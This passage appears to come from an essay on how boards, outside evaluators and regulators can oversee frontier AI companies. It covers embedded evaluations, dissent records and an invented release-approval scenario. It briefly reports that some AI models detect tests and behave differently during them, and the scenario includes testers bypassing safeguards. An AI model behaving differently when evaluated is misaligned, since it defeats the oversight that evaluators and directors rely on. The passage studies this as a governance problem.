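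AI companies have begun to commission second assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. METR's new access is similar to an employee's, and much broader than what Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was published five days after the update but under an earlier agreement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

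OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months with limited access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. He also thinks the work of another assessor, Goodfire, looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A director who hears that four outside groups are examining the models should ask what each group is looking for.

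Evaluators inside a company can examine more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls. A director can understand the result of such a test without following every technical step. However, evaluators could leave a danger unexamined if the company has made no claim about it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors set their own criteria as well as check the company's.

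Outside evaluators mainly lack the power to act on what they find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could halt certain actions, such as training runs above a set size. But they acknowledge that such powers are useless if nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

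*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that legislation cover audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the same proposal would have evaluators rated and assigned, so that companies could not pick the most lenient, and would let the government block risky models. If Congress adopted these ideas, evaluators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access.

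### Options, dissent and dismissal

A board asked to approve a model may see only two choices, release or delay. It could require managers to work out others, such as releasing the model to a few hundred vetted customers or switching off its riskiest abilities. Boards usually have no staff of their own to draft these options, and managers who dislike an option can present it so badly that directors reject it. The board could ask the head of safety or an outside evaluator to draft it instead.

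The list of options should also cover what happens inside the company, because researchers there can keep using a model while its release is delayed. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise from internal use. Regulators would find it hard to demand such options, since most of their powers concern products on the market.

Executives at OpenAI already receive a written dissent before a training run, and a board could insist on reading it before the executives decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterward. The public would see who made the decision, but only an outside supervisor would see the critics' names. Anyone reviewing the decision later would judge whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. A good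 decision can turn out badly, and executives who expect punishment for every bad outcome will be reluctant to write anything down.

A record of objections can't serve as a check on a decision if the objections are added afterward. People can also record objections to protect themselves, until executives treat dissent as routine. A board could ask each critic what evidence would change their mind, which would help separate serious warnings from self-protective ones.

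Boards can replace executives, but when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, he was reinstated within days. Directors who want to use this power need evidence they can show to staff and investors, and a successor who is ready to start. Regulators usually cannot dismiss a chief executive. To guard against leaders using AI to seize power, Forethought recommends information security that even senior executives cannot bypass. This would also help in ordinary disputes, because directors could rely on test records that the chief executive could not alter.

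### An invented example: approving a release

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release a new coding model on Monday. The model is good enough to help criminals break into computer networks, so Larkfield has added safeguards to make it refuse such requests. The chief executive tells the board that the remaining risk is acceptable. The directors have an hour and ask six questions.

| Question | Adequate answer | Evasive answer |
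|---|---|---|
| How often did testers get past the safeguards? | Three times in 40 attempts. We have fixed two of the three weaknesses. | The safeguards performed strongly. |
| Which assumption would change your advice if it were wrong? | That the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. In eight of the 40 attempts it appeared to recognize the test. | We have tested the model extensively. |
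| Who thinks we should wait, and can we speak to them alone? | Two of the nine people on the safeguards team. You have their memo, and both are next door. | The team is aligned. |
| What did the outside reviewers not see? | The final version. They tested one from three weeks ago and saw no records of internal use. | Independent experts have reviewed the model. |
| What could we do besides release it or cancel it? | Offer it to 200 vetted customers for 30 days. We would lose about $40 million in sales. | Any delay would hand the market to our rivals. |
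| What would make us withdraw it, and who decides? | Two confirmed break-ins. Our head of safety, Ana Ruiz, can withdraw it alone. In a drill on May 3 it took her 50 minutes. | We will monitor the situation closely. |

The evasive answers could all be true, but they are inadequate because a director cannot check them or use them to ask more precise questions.

The adequate answers are more useful but not very reassuring. Three successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 7.5 percent, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 percent. A director with no technical training can ask how many attempts a real attacker would get. If each attempt had an independent 7.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 54 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Fixing two weaknesses should lower the rate, but Larkfield has not repeated the tests,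 so nobody knows by how much.

The board could reasonably choose the 30-day trial and ask for another round of tests on the final version. The directors could do this without knowing more about AI than the engineers or deciding which of the nine people on the safeguards team is right.

Executives who face the same six questions before every release will learn to prepare answers that sound adequate. The board can guard against this by choosing one answer each time and asking to see the records behind it. In the convoy dispute, months of questions failed to bring out facts that were later found in the records. The EU's AI Office could require answers to most of the six questions about a model on the European market, but it could not make Larkfield's managers design the trial.

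### How AI staff differ from officers

Unlike military officers, who swear an oath and have no financial stake in the outcome of a war, many AI researchers own part of the company whose model they are judging. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this kind of objection to Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development. Karpf notes that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

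Generals often ask for more troops than a president wants to send. An AI company's product managers are more likely to favor releasing a model too early, while its safety staff may favor caution. In Krishna and Morgan's model, these opposed biases would help a board. But safety researchers may own shares in the company, as other employees do, so their bias may be less opposed to the product managers' than you would expect from their jobs.

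Researchers who leave can also warn the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". But after a researcher resigns, the board has one fewer critic to consult.

Feaver's "right to be wrong" does not extend to a company's directors, because the public does not elect them and they usually owe duties to investors. A board that overrules its safety staff has the legal authority to do so but lacks the democratic claim of a president who overrules a general. Governments have that claim, but a regulator does not command a company's engineers as a president commands officers. The regulator can demand documents, impose fines or restrict sales, but must then wait for the company to respond.

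Knowledge about AI also goes out of date faster than most military knowledge. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building gets faster but checking does not, unanswered questions about one model carry over to the next, which they call "review debt". The two durations do not measure safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

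The most serious difference is that technical staff cannot fully explain or measure their own models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and other technologies. A court could understand a secret program that predicts reoffending if its owner had to disclose how it works. But some recent AI models detect tests and behave differently during them, so Rost argues that even full access to a model does not solve the problem. He made all the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that the most capable models in his sample may also have the weakest rules, so he cannot tell whether the difficulty comes from the models' capability or the weak rules.

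Questioning can reveal only what someone in the company knows or could find out. Kennedy's questions in 1962 likewise could not reveal that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A board can still ask how the staff would discover that they were wrong about a model. If the staff have no good way of finding out, the directors have a reason to prefer a smaller or slower release.

### What tighter control costs

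Strict control can also damage the expertise that governments want to use. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a government cannot get the most from private experts and also control them as tightly as possible. Each arrangement therefore disappoints somebody and leads to another reform. Johansen and Kruck expect the balance a government chooses between expertise and control to depend on how fast technology is changing and how intense the competition with other powers is.

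| | Moderate international competition | Strong international competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Government and companies pool their expertise | Government builds its own expertise to replace the companies' |
| **Strong technological change** | Voluntary codes with little enforcement | Binding rules with monitoring and penalties |

Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, from the 1990s to the early 2020s. They find all four arrangements. In the 2000s, when control was loose, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a program to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The government lacked the skilled staff to oversee the company properly, and it canceled the program. In the later 2010s the Pentagon tried to build more AI expertise of its own, but private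 companies outcompeted it for talent. It then relied more on companies again and supervised them more strictly.

This case covers one country and one technology, which Johansen and Kruck chose because they expected a strong trade-off. Their account also depends on technological change having been moderate in the later 2010s. They point to a plateau in AI patents, but researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

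Technological change and international competition are both strong in 2026, so the theory predicts binding rules. The European Union and several American states have adopted some. At the federal level, however, companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent evaluators. The accord looks closer to a voluntary code than to binding rules. This is a reason not to rely on the theory to predict how governments will oversee AI companies, though it is not a decisive failure, because the theory concerns military innovation.

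The trade-off is a better basis for choosing which practices to try first. Asking Larkfield's engineers for a failure rate takes some of their time but leaves them free to decide how to build the model. Telling them how to train it would replace their judgement with that of people who know less. Boards and regulators can therefore ask many more questions and still get most of the benefit of the engineers' expertise. They also need the power to stop a release or a training run because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a warning has little effect if its recipient knows that no order will follow.
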